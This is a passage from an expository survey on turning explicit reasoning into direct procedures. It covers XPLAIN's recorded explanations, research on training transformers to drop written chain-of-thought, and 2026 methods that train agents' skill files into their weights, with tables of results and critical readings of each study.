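To supply the missing reasons, Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, proposed that a computer should write the working program from stated knowledge and keep a record of how it did so. He objected to the more obvious method, writing a note beside each rule, because programmers can change the code without changing the note and would have to anticipate every question.

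Swartout tried this on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not much larger than the helpful one. The original program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, could translate its own code into English. It could report that it had multiplied the dose by 0.75 because of high calcium in the blood, but not why calcium mattered.

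XPLAIN started with two separate bodies of knowledge. One held facts about causes, without any advice about what to do. For example, high calcium, low potassium and digitalis all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The other body of knowledge held general principles of treatment. One principle, in plain words, was:

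- Look for any condition that causes a dangerous change that the drug also causes. IF the patient has that condition, THEN reduce the dose. Otherwise, keep the dose the same.

An automatic program writer compared this principle with the facts and found that high calcium and low potassium both fitted it. It then wrote one instruction to reduce the dose for high calcium and another for low potassium.

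The writer also had to determine how the program should handle a patient with both conditions. It checked that neither condition caused the other, because if one did, reducing the dose for both would count the same problem twice. It also checked that the two together were more dangerous than either alone. Both checks succeeded, so it had the program make the reductions one after the other. Each reduction multiplied the dose by a factor rather than subtracting from it, so that several reductions could never produce a negative dose. In one example, high calcium reduced a dose from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If low potassium called for the same reduction, a patient with both conditions would receive 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16.

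The record of these steps formed a tree, with the goal of giving digitalis at the top and instructions at the bottom. When the finished program asked for a patient's potassium level and the user typed "why", XPLAIN used the tree to find the principle and facts behind the question. It answered that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart's rhythm less stable, that this could lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that the program would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. Soar traces its steps in a similar way when it builds a chunk, but the chunk doesn't keep the intermediate steps.

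The working program did not have to repeat the medical argument for each patient, because the writer had already gone through it once. The reasons stayed in the tree, where anyone could ask for them. XPLAIN shows that a system can turn knowledge into direct instructions and keep access to the reasons, if it saves them when it writes the instructions.

Working through the derivation also exposed a mistake. The original Advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as increasing the heart's sensitivity to digitalis. When Swartout and his colleagues tried to fit it into the new system, they found that its effect didn't add to the others in the way the principle required. They went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in a different part of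 the calculation. The old program had been reducing the dose for the wrong reason, and its explanations could never have revealed this.

To correct XPLAIN's knowledge, an author could change a fact and run the program writer again, which would update every part of the program that used that fact. Swartout used much of the same causal knowledge both to anticipate poisoning and to recognise its signs, so a single correction could affect both tasks. He thought an index showing where the program used each fact would be fairly easy to add, but he hadn't built one.

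Most of the effort went into writing down the facts and principles in a suitable form. Swartout had first planned to produce the record by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too difficult. He found that a computer with enough knowledge to explain a program properly needed little more to write it. He also considered recovering the reasons from a finished program, but that would require just as much medical knowledge, and the same instructions might have more than one explanation.

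XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. The missing parts included the model of how the body removes digitalis, where the correction for myxedema belonged. The explanations in Swartout's examples are clearly more informative than the old program's, but he reported no test of whether physicians understood or trusted them more.

XPLAIN also still lacked some reasons. It couldn't explain the checks it made before combining two dose reductions, although whether two conditions add to each other's danger is a medical question. The developer had to supply the numbers it needed, such as the 0.8 for high calcium, so it could explain why a patient's dose should go down but not why it should go down by a fifth.

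## Transformers trained to calculate without writing the steps

XPLAIN kept a record of the reasoning that its finished program skipped. Researchers have also trained language models to skip their reasoning, usually without keeping a record. The model first learns to write out a calculation line by line. Researchers then remove the lines over further training until the model goes straight from the question to the answer. This process, called internalisation, looks a lot like the compilation that Anderson proposed for people, except that researchers can control which steps the learner sees at each stage.

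The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single digits. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes what each position has collected. One pass through all the layers produces one token. A model that writes twenty one-token steps therefore makes twenty passes, while one that answers immediately must compute the first token of its answer in a single pass.

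### Removing the steps a few at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) pointed out that written steps serve two purposes. During training they show the model how to do the calculation, and afterwards the model uses them as scratch paper. Deng and colleagues wanted to use the steps for training and then have the model calculate without writing them.

In one example, 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the two partial results of long multiplication, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. It writes every number backwards, units first, because that makes the digits easier to predict. The partial results and the plus sign take up six tokens. Once the model can produce them, the researchers delete the first of these tokens from the training examples and continue training. They then delete the next, and so on, until the examples contain only the question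 and the answer.

At each stage, training tries to minimise

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

where x is the question, y is the answer, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the written steps, s is the number removed so far, and P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text. When s reaches m, only −log P(y | x) is left. That is exactly what direct training minimises from the beginning, so the two methods end with the same training task. What differs is the weights the model brings to it.

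Each deletion changes the task suddenly, which made early training runs unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset part of the training algorithm after every deletion. In about 2 per cent of cases, they also removed extra tokens ahead of schedule to make the next stage less abrupt.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights that was already old and tiny by the standards of 2024:

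| Digits in each number | Tokens of written steps | Correct with written steps | Correct after direct training | Correct after step-by-step removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The final model was also 11 times faster on nine-digit numbers than the model that wrote its steps. But both numbers in every nine-digit test problem had nine digits, so the 99 per cent score doesn't measure whether the model could multiply a nine-digit number by a three-digit one.

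With eleven digits, the small model could no longer learn to calculate without writing any steps. When the researchers stopped training with some of the steps still written out, it got more than 70 per cent of the answers right and worked four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

School word problems were harder. Mistral 7B, a much larger model, solved 68 per cent of them with written steps, 51 per cent after the steps were gradually removed during training, and 38 per cent when trained without steps from the start. For another model, Phi-3, the figures were 74, 31 and 28 per cent, so gradual removal improved on training without steps by only three percentage points.

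### Training on the answers alone

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model, Llama-2-70B-chat, answer questions by a slow method, kept only the final answers, and fine-tuned the same model to give those answers directly. They didn't need an answer key. For most tasks, the model answered each question several times and they kept the majority answer. When the task was to compare two replies, they kept a verdict only if it stayed the same after they swapped the order of the replies.

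| Task | Direct answers before training | Slow method | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of given words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answering questions that contain a biased opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging two replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

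In three of the tasks, the trained model did better than the slow method it had learned from, partly because the filtering removed many of the slow method's mistakes. Without the filter, the score on the last-letter task was 87.5 per cent. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own filtered direct answers, without using the slow method, it reached 69.5 per cent. So more than half of the improvement on that task didn't require moving any reasoning into the weights.

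To judge replies, the slow method listed criteria suited to the request, scored each reply on each one and averaged the scores. This took about 2,100 tokens, while the trained model used four. A user who disagrees with a verdict can no longer look for the criterion behind it. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the criteria are missing because nobody included them, in this case in the training examples. The model could perhaps list criteria on request, but they might not have affected its verdict.

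The word problems didn't transfer at all. Deng and colleagues' best model reached 51 per cent on the same benchmark, but their gradual method may not explain the difference, because the experiments differed in other ways too. Yu and colleagues had 7,461 training examples, and only about 57 per cent of the answers in them were correct. Deng and colleagues had 378,000 examples and used different models.

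### The same outputs in less time

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, gave the idea an exact definition. It starts with a network and a slow procedure that runs the network, perhaps many times, to reach an answer. A second network of the same design, with different weights, internalises the procedure if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the same output as the slow procedure for every input.
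- It takes less time on every input.

Requiring the same design is meant to reflect human practice, which changes one brain. It rules out the common technique of training a small network to imitate a large one with a different design.

For written steps, the saving in time is easy to work out. Suppose one pass over a text of n tokens takes time r(n). A model that writes T tokens, the last of which is the answer, reads a text that grows by one token each time, so it needs at least

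r(n) + r(n+1) + … + r(n+T−1)

while the direct model needs only r(n). If the question has 26 tokens, T is 25 and time is proportional to length, the sum is 26 + 27 + … + 50 = 950, against 26. Real software saves some of its work between passes, so the practical gain is smaller.

The definition also covers programs that don't reason in words. AlphaGo Zero, Google's 2017 Go program, searched through possible continuations of the game before each move. Training then adjusted its network to suggest immediately the moves that the search had favoured. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had done something similar in 1959. AlphaGo Zero continued to search after this training, and the improved network made its search stronger.

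The definition does not include the intermediate steps, so a network can satisfy both conditions whether it works through them internally or reaches the same answers in some unrelated way.

Tsilivis and colleagues also give a looser version, which requires only that the fast network's average error be close to the slow procedure's on a particular range of inputs. The two can therefore make different mistakes, and the network's behavior outside that range doesn't matter. The networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained meet only this version.

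### Counting round a clock

To study internalisation in a simple setting, Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to act as counters. A counter modulo n adds each input σ to its current state q and wraps round when it reaches n, like a clock with n hours, so the next state is (q + σ) mod n.

A counter modulo 5 that starts at 0 and receives 3, 4, 1 and 2 goes through these states:

1. 0 + 3 = 3
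2. 3 + 4 = 7, which wraps round to 2
3. 2 + 1 = 3
4. 3 + 2 = 5, which wraps round to 0

With written steps, a model produces 3, 2, 3, 0. A shortcut is to add all the inputs at once. They sum to 10, a multiple of 5, so the final state is 0. A network that worked this way would get the right answer without ever computing that the counter was at 2 after the second input.

Adding everything up works for a counter because the order of the inputs doesn't affect the result. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested a task in which order does matter, because each input rearranges three objects. A network can still take a shortcut by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes five rounds for 25 inputs, whereas following the inputs one at a time takes 25 steps.

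They compared three orders in which to remove the written states. For the example above, the training examples would contain these states at each stage:

| Stage | Removing from the left | Removing from the right | Taking longer leaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 3, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(At stage 3, the 3 in the "left" column is the state after the third input, while the 3 in the "right" column is the state after the first.)

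In the main experiments the counters received 15, 20 or 25 inputs and the transformers had four layers. The researchers repeated each combination 30 times with different random starting points. In each run the transformer either learned the task well or stayed close to guessing, so they counted a run as successful if accuracy on new sequences exceeded 95 per cent. The transformers couldn't memorise the sequences, because a counter modulo 5 with 25 inputs has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences and each network saw 6.4 million.

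Direct training failed, but the network learned when every state was written out. Removing these written states from the left often produced a network that gave the final state immediately and got almost every sequence right.

The order in which the states were removed mattered a great deal. In a comparison on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, removing them from the left worked about a third of the time, while removing them from the right never worked. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is because the network has to do a one-step addition at some positions in the text and an addition with a growing number of inputs at another. The harder addition stays in the same place when states are removed from the left, but moves at every stage when they are removed from the right, so the network has to learn it again.

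### Inputs unlike the training set

The internalised counters did much worse on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs drawn differently from those in training. During training, every input from 0 to n − 1 was equally likely, whereas the second test favoured large inputs. For a counter modulo 5, this raises the average input from 2 to 3.2 and the average total over 25 inputs from 50 to 80.

Models that wrote out every state lost little or no accuracy on this test, but far fewer of the internalised networks passed it. Tsilivis and colleagues also followed individual runs with counters modulo 3 and modulo 4. As training removed more of the written states, the networks became progressively less accurate on the unusual inputs, though they still did well on ordinary ones.

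The shortcut helps explain this. A network that writes its steps only adds two numbers between 0 and 4 at a time, and it trains on all 25 combinations constantly. A network that adds everything at once has to wrap the total back into that range. Totals in training cluster around 50, and a total as high as 80 almost never occurs because it is more than four standard deviations above the average. Tsilivis and colleagues similarly suspect that a single feed-forward network has trouble learning to wrap a sum of many numbers reliably when its training sequences are all drawn uniformly.

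More layers improved accuracy on unusual inputs for the counter modulo 2. They didn't cure the problem for counters modulo 3 or 5.

### Why a counter modulo 17 is harder than one modulo 15

The researchers also trained networks on every counter from modulo 3 to modulo 17. Success dropped noticeably when the modulus was prime. Counters modulo 13 and 17, for instance, were harder to internalise than those modulo 14, 15 and 16. Widening the feed-forward part of each layer from 256 units to 2,048 helped, but less for the prime counters.

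Their proposed explanation uses the Chinese remainder theorem. A counter modulo 15 is equivalent to a counter modulo 3 and a counter modulo 5 running in parallel. For example, 7 + 11 is 18, which wraps round to 3. The remainders of 7 are 1 (modulo 3) and 2 (modulo 5), and those of 11 are 2 and 1. Adding the remainders within each counter gives 0 and 3, and the only number below 15 with those remainders is 3. A counter modulo a prime can't be split this way.

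Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a transformer can use this trick. The feed-forward width it needs grows with the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The sum is 3 + 5 = 8 for a counter modulo 15, and 17 for a counter modulo 17. Earlier work had guaranteed only a width that grows with the square of the number of states.

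The theorem shows that a compact network exists, but not that training will find it, and the researchers present the link to their experiments as a conjecture. The counter modulo 16 is an awkward case for that conjecture. It was among the easier counters to internalise, even though 16 is a single prime power (2⁴), so its sum is 16, barely lower than the sum for 17.

### Width, depth and the missing copy

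After internalisation, the network might still go through the steps without writing them, with one layer replacing each written line. If so, some method might be able to read the steps from the network.

If this guess is right, deep networks should internalise best. Tsilivis and colleagues tested it on a counter modulo 7 with 25 inputs, using networks with roughly equal numbers of weights but different shapes. At about 20 million weights, one network had 4 layers with a feed-forward width of 4,096, another had 10 layers with a width of 1,024, and the deepest had 25 layers with a width of 512. The deepest network had a layer for every step but was poorly suited to the task. Extra width improved the chances of success more than extra depth did, and the result was the same for counters modulo 11 and 13.

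The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth, because the 25-layer networks also had fewer attention heads (the separate channels through which attention collects information) in each layer. Other experiments in the paper show that more heads improve the chances of internalisation. Very deep, narrow networks may also be harder to train.

Better evidence comes from the networks with a single layer. Some of them internalised counters successfully, and one layer can't perform 25 steps that each depend on the one before, so these networks must have found the answer in a more parallel way. If they did something like adding all the inputs, they never calculated the state after the tenth input, so there is no hidden record of it. Such a network would need a new calculation to list the states, much as a typist who never memorised the keyboard has to work out where the keys are when someone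 asks.

### What the parity theorem proves

Tsilivis and colleagues proved that internalisation works for one task. A network receives d bits, each 0 or 1, and must compute whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd, without being given their positions.

This is very hard to learn from answers alone. If 9 of the 20 bits affect the answer, there are 167,960 possible sets, and a guess that gets 8 of the 9 bits right still predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell that it is close.

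Written steps remove the difficulty by giving the running result, odd (1) or even (0), after each relevant bit. If those bits are 1, 0 and 1, the steps are 1, 1 and 0. The first step repeats the first relevant bit, so it shows the network which bit that is. Each later step depends on the previous step and one new bit.

The theorem says that a simplified transformer will, with high probability, first learn to write all the steps and then, as training removes them from the left, learn to give the final answer directly. It will be right on every possible input. The number of examples and the running time grow only as a power of d. The simplifications are considerable:

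- The network has one layer and one attention head, and leaves out a standard operation (softmax) that normally turns attention scores into proportions.
- Attention depends only on where a bit is, and ignores its value.
- The feed-forward part is fixed in advance and already knows how to tell odd numbers from even ones.
- The starting weights already direct each step towards the one before it, and the training procedure rounds the weights to whole numbers after each stage.

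Rounding seems to be a convenience for the proof, since a small experiment with 20 bits worked without it. The fixed feed-forward part matters more, because training only has to find which bits are relevant, and each stage adds one new bit to those the network has already found.

The finished network gives a weight of −1 to the nine bits that count and 0 to all the others, adds up the weighted bits, and checks whether the total is odd. This is the whole calculation, and it doesn't use the running results the network learned from. In this case, at least, internalisation clearly replaced the steps with a different method.

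The theorem guarantees correct answers on every input, but the trained counters failed on unusual ones. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this mismatch mainly to the fixed feed-forward part. A component that can determine whether any whole number is odd or even will handle an unusually large total correctly, but the trained counters had to learn how to wrap their totals from examples.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had announced a similar proof a month earlier in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, and each paper describes its own proof as the first. Huang and colleagues remove the written steps in chunks of increasing size, so parity over 16 bits takes four stages instead of about sixteen. Their transformer has several layers, and in their experiments deeper layers progressively took over the reasoning, which is closer to the picture of steps moving down into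 the network. The two results are compatible because the theorems concern different designs, but together they make it risky to generalise about where the steps go.

### Inside a network that multiplies

Multiplication is a useful test of this because its partial results are hard to avoid. In 12 × 34, the tens digit of the answer depends on 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, plus anything carried from 2 × 4. With longer numbers, a middle digit of the answer depends on many such pairs of digits, spread across both numbers.

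In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues (2025) analysed a transformer that had learned to multiply while the written steps were gradually removed from its training. They found that the network computed products of pairs of digits, then used attention to store them at earlier positions in the text and retrieve the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. They could also read the running sum for a digit from the network's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple statistical tool.

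So this network does keep partial results, unlike the one in the parity theorem. A researcher can read them with a probe, as with some of the intermediate results found inside the language model Claude. This is inspection from outside, like a programmer printing out Soar's rules. It doesn't show that the network could use its partial results to answer a question about how it reached the final one.

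Bai and colleagues also found that direct training fails because the network never forms the links between distant digits and settles into a partial solution that further training doesn't improve. When they added a second training goal, predicting the running sum, the network learned to multiply without seeing written steps. The steps had apparently helped by training the network to keep track of the right quantities, which another training goal could also do.

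### Extra passes without words

Some researchers give a model extra passes before it answers but let it fill them with numbers instead of words. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, tested several such designs on two small models, GPT-2 and a version of Qwen-3 with 600 million weights. In one test, the models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65).

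Accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles went from three numbers to five, and allowing more wordless steps helped only slightly. On school word problems, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the number of wordless steps increased, and sometimes dipped. The extra steps made the models better at predicting ordinary text, but apparently did little that resembled working through a problem. These models are too small to show how much the largest current models can do without writing anything down.

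### One model that can do both

A model can also learn to answer directly when some of its training examples keep the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained counters on a mixture of examples, some with all the states, some with a few, and some with only the final answer. In each example, a token just before the answer indicated how long the answer should be. The mixture took no more training examples than gradual removal.

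The resulting models could answer immediately or write out the full working, depending on that token. They did better on the unusual inputs when they wrote out the working, which models trained by gradual removal could no longer do. Since the weights could hold both ways of answering, it was the training schedule that caused the loss of the written procedure.

If the model answers directly that a counter ends at 0, the user can check by asking it to write out the states and seeing whether the result agrees. If the written version goes wrong, the user can see at which state. But the written states describe how the model gets its answer when it writes them. When it answers directly, it may add up all the inputs instead, and a fault in that shortcut wouldn't appear in the list of states.

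## Agents whose written skills are trained into the model

In those experiments, researchers removed steps of the model's own working. Language models also follow instructions that others have written, and in 2026 several research groups tried to train such instructions into the weights.

An agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. Everything the model reads before it chooses is its context, and any knowledge it needs that isn't in the context has to come from its weights.

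A skill file is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads into its context when a task requires them. Products such as the coding agent Claude Code use skill files.

### A procedure kept as text

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, worked partly with ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by issuing commands such as "open fridge 1". Their skill file on heating things has entries that amount to this:

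- **Get the right object first.** WHEN you have spotted something that might be the target, and before you use any appliance, check that it is the exact object in the task and pick it up.
- **Open, then heat.** WHEN you are at the microwave with the object in hand, open the door, put the object in and heat it.

The content is procedural, since each entry gives a condition and an action, much like a production rule in ACT. But the form is declarative, because an entry does nothing until a model reads it and works out how it applies to the kitchen in front of it. Anderson's geometry students used their textbook in the same way. A person or a different agent can also read the file. Anyone who can write a sentence can add an exception or delete an entry, which is close to what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker.

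An agent with the file in its context should therefore do well on all three tests of access. It can quote the line about the microwave door, use it to spot the fault in somebody else's plan, and work from a new version as soon as someone edits the file. These tests don't show whether the agent will do what the file says.

### What the files are worth

*SkillsBench* (2026) measured this by running the same tasks with and without skill files. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, files that people had prepared raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across combinations. Short procedural files helped more than exhaustive documentation.

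*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes an earlier round of the same benchmark. Prepared files raised the average success rate from 24.3 to 40.6 per cent, but files that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. Even the prepared files lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks, in the worst case by 39.3 points. Drops like that occurred on tasks that the model already did well, where the file gave it conflicting advice.

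The benchmark also helps the agent by giving it the right files. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) removed that help in stages. Performance fell substantially when the agent had to decide whether to load the prepared files, and when it had to pick them out from irrelevant ones. In the hardest settings, it had to search a collection of 34,000 files.

The other drawback is length, because the file stays in the context and the model processes it again at every step. In Lu and colleagues' tests of an untrained model with 3 billion weights, adding skills raised the average context on ALFWorld from 1,210 to 2,300 tokens per step, or about 33,000 extra tokens over a 30-step chore.

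### SKILL0: taking the files away

Lu and colleagues also objected that a model following a file hasn't learned anything, because it loses the competence when the file is removed. They cite Anderson's 1982 article on how humans move from explicit instruction to autonomous skill, and describe agents that always read their skills as stuck in the first stage. SKILL0 is their attempt to get an agent to the second stage.

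The comparison is inexact because Anderson's learner still has the original facts after practice, whereas the researchers in SKILL0 take the instructions away. The training rewards the agent for succeeding at the task, with a bonus for a compact context, but not for remembering the instructions.

SKILL0 uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. On ALFWorld, the agent tries each task eight times, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices in the more successful attempts more likely. At first the agent has a full library of skill files, which includes general advice, such as searching every plausible place once before returning to any, and files for particular kinds of chore.

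Every ten training steps, the researchers test how useful each file still is. They set aside a group of practice tasks for each one and compare the agent's success with and without skills:

Δ = success rate with skills − success rate without skills

As an invented example, suppose the agent completes 80 per cent of heating tasks with skills and 60 per cent without, so Δ is 20 points. For cleaning tasks the figures are 90 and 92, so Δ is −2. The heating file stays and the cleaning file goes. (In the published algorithm, the "with" condition supplies all the files still in use, so Δ doesn't strictly isolate one file.)

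A shrinking budget also limits how many files can stay. With N files and S stages of training, the limit at stage s is

N × (S − s) / (S − 1), rounded up

With six files and three stages, this gives budgets of 6, 3 and 0 files. If more files pass the test than the budget allows, the agent keeps those with the largest Δ. In the last stage it practises without any files, and it also runs without them afterwards.

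Early in training, the files made little difference because the agent had not yet learned to act on them. Their usefulness, Δ, grew as the agent learned to follow the instructions, then shrank towards zero as the budget tightened.

### The scores and what else could explain them

Lu and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights and compared their method with several others. GRPO uses the same basic kind of reinforcement learning, but without skills. AgentOCR also has no skills, but it turns the record of earlier steps into a picture, which uses fewer tokens than the text would. SkillRL trains with skills and keeps them in the context afterwards.

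| Method | Skills in context when tested | History as images | ALFWorld, 3B | Tokens per step, 3B | ALFWorld, 7B | Search questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | No | 79.9% | 1,020 | 81.8% | 41.9% |
| AgentOCR | No | Yes | 78.2% | 380 | 81.2% | 40.1% |
| SkillRL | Yes | No | 82.4% | 2,210 | 89.9% | 47.1% |
| SKILL0 | No | Yes | 87.9% | 380 | 89.8% | 44.4% |

The smaller SKILL0 agent beats SkillRL by 5.5 points on ALFWorld with about a sixth of the context. But Lu and colleagues ran the small SkillRL model themselves and left out two of its parts, an initial round of training and skill updates during training. With the larger model, SkillRL matches SKILL0 on ALFWorld and beats it on questions that require a search engine. So the evidence that an agent without skill files can outperform one with them comes from a comparison with a weakened version of SkillRL.

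The saving in tokens also has two sources, because SKILL0 uses AgentOCR's picture method. AgentOCR, which never had any skills to remove, uses the same 380 tokens as SKILL0. Moving from SkillRL to GRPO drops the skills but keeps plain text, and saves 1,190 tokens. Moving from GRPO to SKILL0 replaces the text with pictures and saves another 640. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds of the saving comes from dropping the skills and the rest from the pictures.

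Lu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in WebShop, a simulated online shop, by testing the same trained 3B agent with and without the skill files. The files no longer improved its results. It bought the right product in 64.1 per cent of tasks with them and 66.4 per cent without, a difference of three tasks out of 128. It used 940 tokens per step with the files and 490 without.

On search questions, SKILL0's small model averages 40.8 per cent over seven question sets, against 36.4 for GRPO. The lead comes from one set, Bamboogle, where SKILL0 scores 63.7 and GRPO 26.4. On the other six, GRPO is slightly ahead on average, at 38.1 against 37.0.

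The best evidence that withdrawing the files during training matters comes from agents that trained with all six throughout. They scored 85.9 per cent on ALFWorld with the files and 72.6 per cent without them. On heating tasks, their score fell from 95.2 to 25.8 per cent. These agents had practised heating tasks many times and still depended on the files, so practice alone had not moved the instructions into the weights, or at least not enough for the agents to do the tasks reliably without them.

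The results depend on the schedule for withdrawing files, though. Lu and colleagues argue that withdrawing them in small steps keeps training stable, but when they used five stages (6, 4, 2, 1 and 0 files), the final agent scored 71.1 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for an agent trained without any files.

### Referring to a file that isn't there

A simpler method needs no reinforcement learning. Researchers run the model on a set of tasks with the file in its context, keep the successful runs, and fine-tune the same model on those runs with the file deleted from the input. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* that this can teach a model to cite guidance that is no longer in its context.

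The problem is in the agent's written reasoning. In one run on a visual puzzle, an agent wrote that, according to the task guidance, it needed to create a certain program file. The statement was true then, but training still pushes the model to produce it when the guidance is no longer in the input.

Liu and colleagues tested models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights on ALFWorld, WebShop and the puzzles. Between 18.3 and 75.4 per cent of the successful runs contained at least one reference that had no basis once the skill file was removed. After fine-tuning, the models made such references in 12.2 to 46.0 per cent of test runs, although their context contained no skill file. One agent searched a desk for a lamp "according to the skills". Another cited a "Destination First Policy", a title that could only have come from the missing file.

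These remarks misdescribe what the agent is reading, though they are roughly right about where its habit came from. They also show that training had put some of the file's wording into the weights. But the model had trained on sentences just like these remarks, so its repeating one is weak evidence that it could produce the rest of the file on request.

Asking the agent not to mention the file made the problem worse. On 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, the share of runs that referred to text that would later be missing rose from 38.9 to 51.9 per cent, partly because the agent began to refer to the instruction itself.

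Liu and colleagues' repair finds the offending sentences before fine-tuning. For each token in a sentence, they compare how probable the original model finds it with and without the file:

log P(token | file present) − log P(token | file absent)

A phrase such as "according to the skill" is much easier to predict when a skill file is in the model's context, but so is a good plan that the file recommends. The detector therefore also uses the network's internal activity, which helps it distinguish "I should check the container" from the same words attributed to a source. Researchers can then rewrite the sentences it flags or mask them, which keeps them in the text without training the model to produce them.

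Masking reduced the false references by 72.5 to 94.6 per cent without significantly changing task success. For the smaller model on WebShop, masking only 1.21 per cent of the tokens cut the share of runs with false references from 46.0 to 3.4 per cent. Masking a similar amount of randomly chosen reasoning left the share at 49.4 per cent, so the reduction depended on which sentences were masked. Sixty further updates of reinforcement learning left most of the references in place, since the reward depends only on finishing the task.

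The repaired agent writes that it is looking for the lamp on the desk because a lamp is likely to be there. This explanation is better than citing a document the reader can't find, but it also removes the only visible clue that the habit came from a file.

### Two changes to the training

*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) changes how training assigns credit. In SKILL0, all the attempts at a task within one update have the same context, so a success that depended on the file gets as much credit as one that would have happened without it. SKILLC makes some of the attempts with the file and some without. If the attempts with the file do better, it adds a bonus to the scores of those without it and subtracts the same amount from the scores of those with it. The bonus shrinks as the gap between the two groups narrows.

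Averaged over five runs, SKILLC scored 90.6 per cent on ALFWorld without files, against 85.9 for SKILL0. It did worse on the simplest chore, picking something up and putting it somewhere, at 88.5 per cent against 100. Lin and colleagues think this is because the file makes too little difference on that chore to give a useful signal.

In *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead practises without skills first, then writes its own from its successful runs. It keeps a skill only if it does better with the skill than without it. This filtering may be why its skills helped when the self-written files in the benchmark didn't. The agent succeeded on 80.5 per cent of WebShop tasks with the skills in its context and 71.9 per cent without them. After a final phase that trained the useful behaviour into the weights, it reached 81.3 per cent without any skills in the context.

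In that phase, SIRI copies only the actions, not the reasoning, from the runs that had help. This should keep the agent from learning to cite guidance that isn't there, though He and colleagues didn't test this.

Ordinary practice, without written skills, can match or beat some of these methods. Lin and colleagues' own table lists GiGPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses no skills at any point, at 90.8 per cent on ALFWorld, slightly above SKILLC. SIRI scores higher, at 93.0. When Liu and colleagues reran SKILL0 on a newer model, it reached 81.0 per cent after 19.1 hours, while GRPO without skills reached 92.0 in 5.7 hours. That was a single run of each, with SKILL0's code moved to a different training system, so it doesn't show that the method fails. But household chores may be so easy to learn by trial and error that agents don't need skill files. The files should matter more where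 an agent is unlikely to find the right procedure by chance, such as a company's rules for approving refunds.

### Changing a rule

Suppose the kitchen gets a new microwave that has to warm up before anything goes in. If the agent uses a skill file, someone can change one line, and the agent will read the new version the next time it heats something. A few tests would still be sensible, because the agent might ignore the line or another file might contradict it. If the change is a mistake, someone can easily restore the old line.

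Once the skill is in the weights, there is no line to change. The operator could correct the file, have a model produce new runs that follow it, and train again. The 19.1 hours for SKILL0 give some idea of the cost. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning took only about 1.25 hours, but this leaves out the time needed to produce the runs and process them. The operator would then have to retest the other chores as well, since training on the new rule adjusts the same weights that hold everything else. (Researchers have also tried to change single facts in a model's weights directly, but a procedure spread over many actions is a different target.)

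An easier option is to put the corrected line back into the context and hope that the agent follows it instead of its habit. When Lu and colleagues gave SKILL0's trained 3B agent its old files back, its overall score on ALFWorld fell from 87.9 to 86.3 per cent, and its score on heating tasks fell from 86.7 to 77.8 per cent. But those files agreed with the agent's training, so the results give little guidance on whether a correction would override it. Liu and colleagues worry that an agent that recalls rules no longer in its context may keep following them even when they conflict with its visible instructions.

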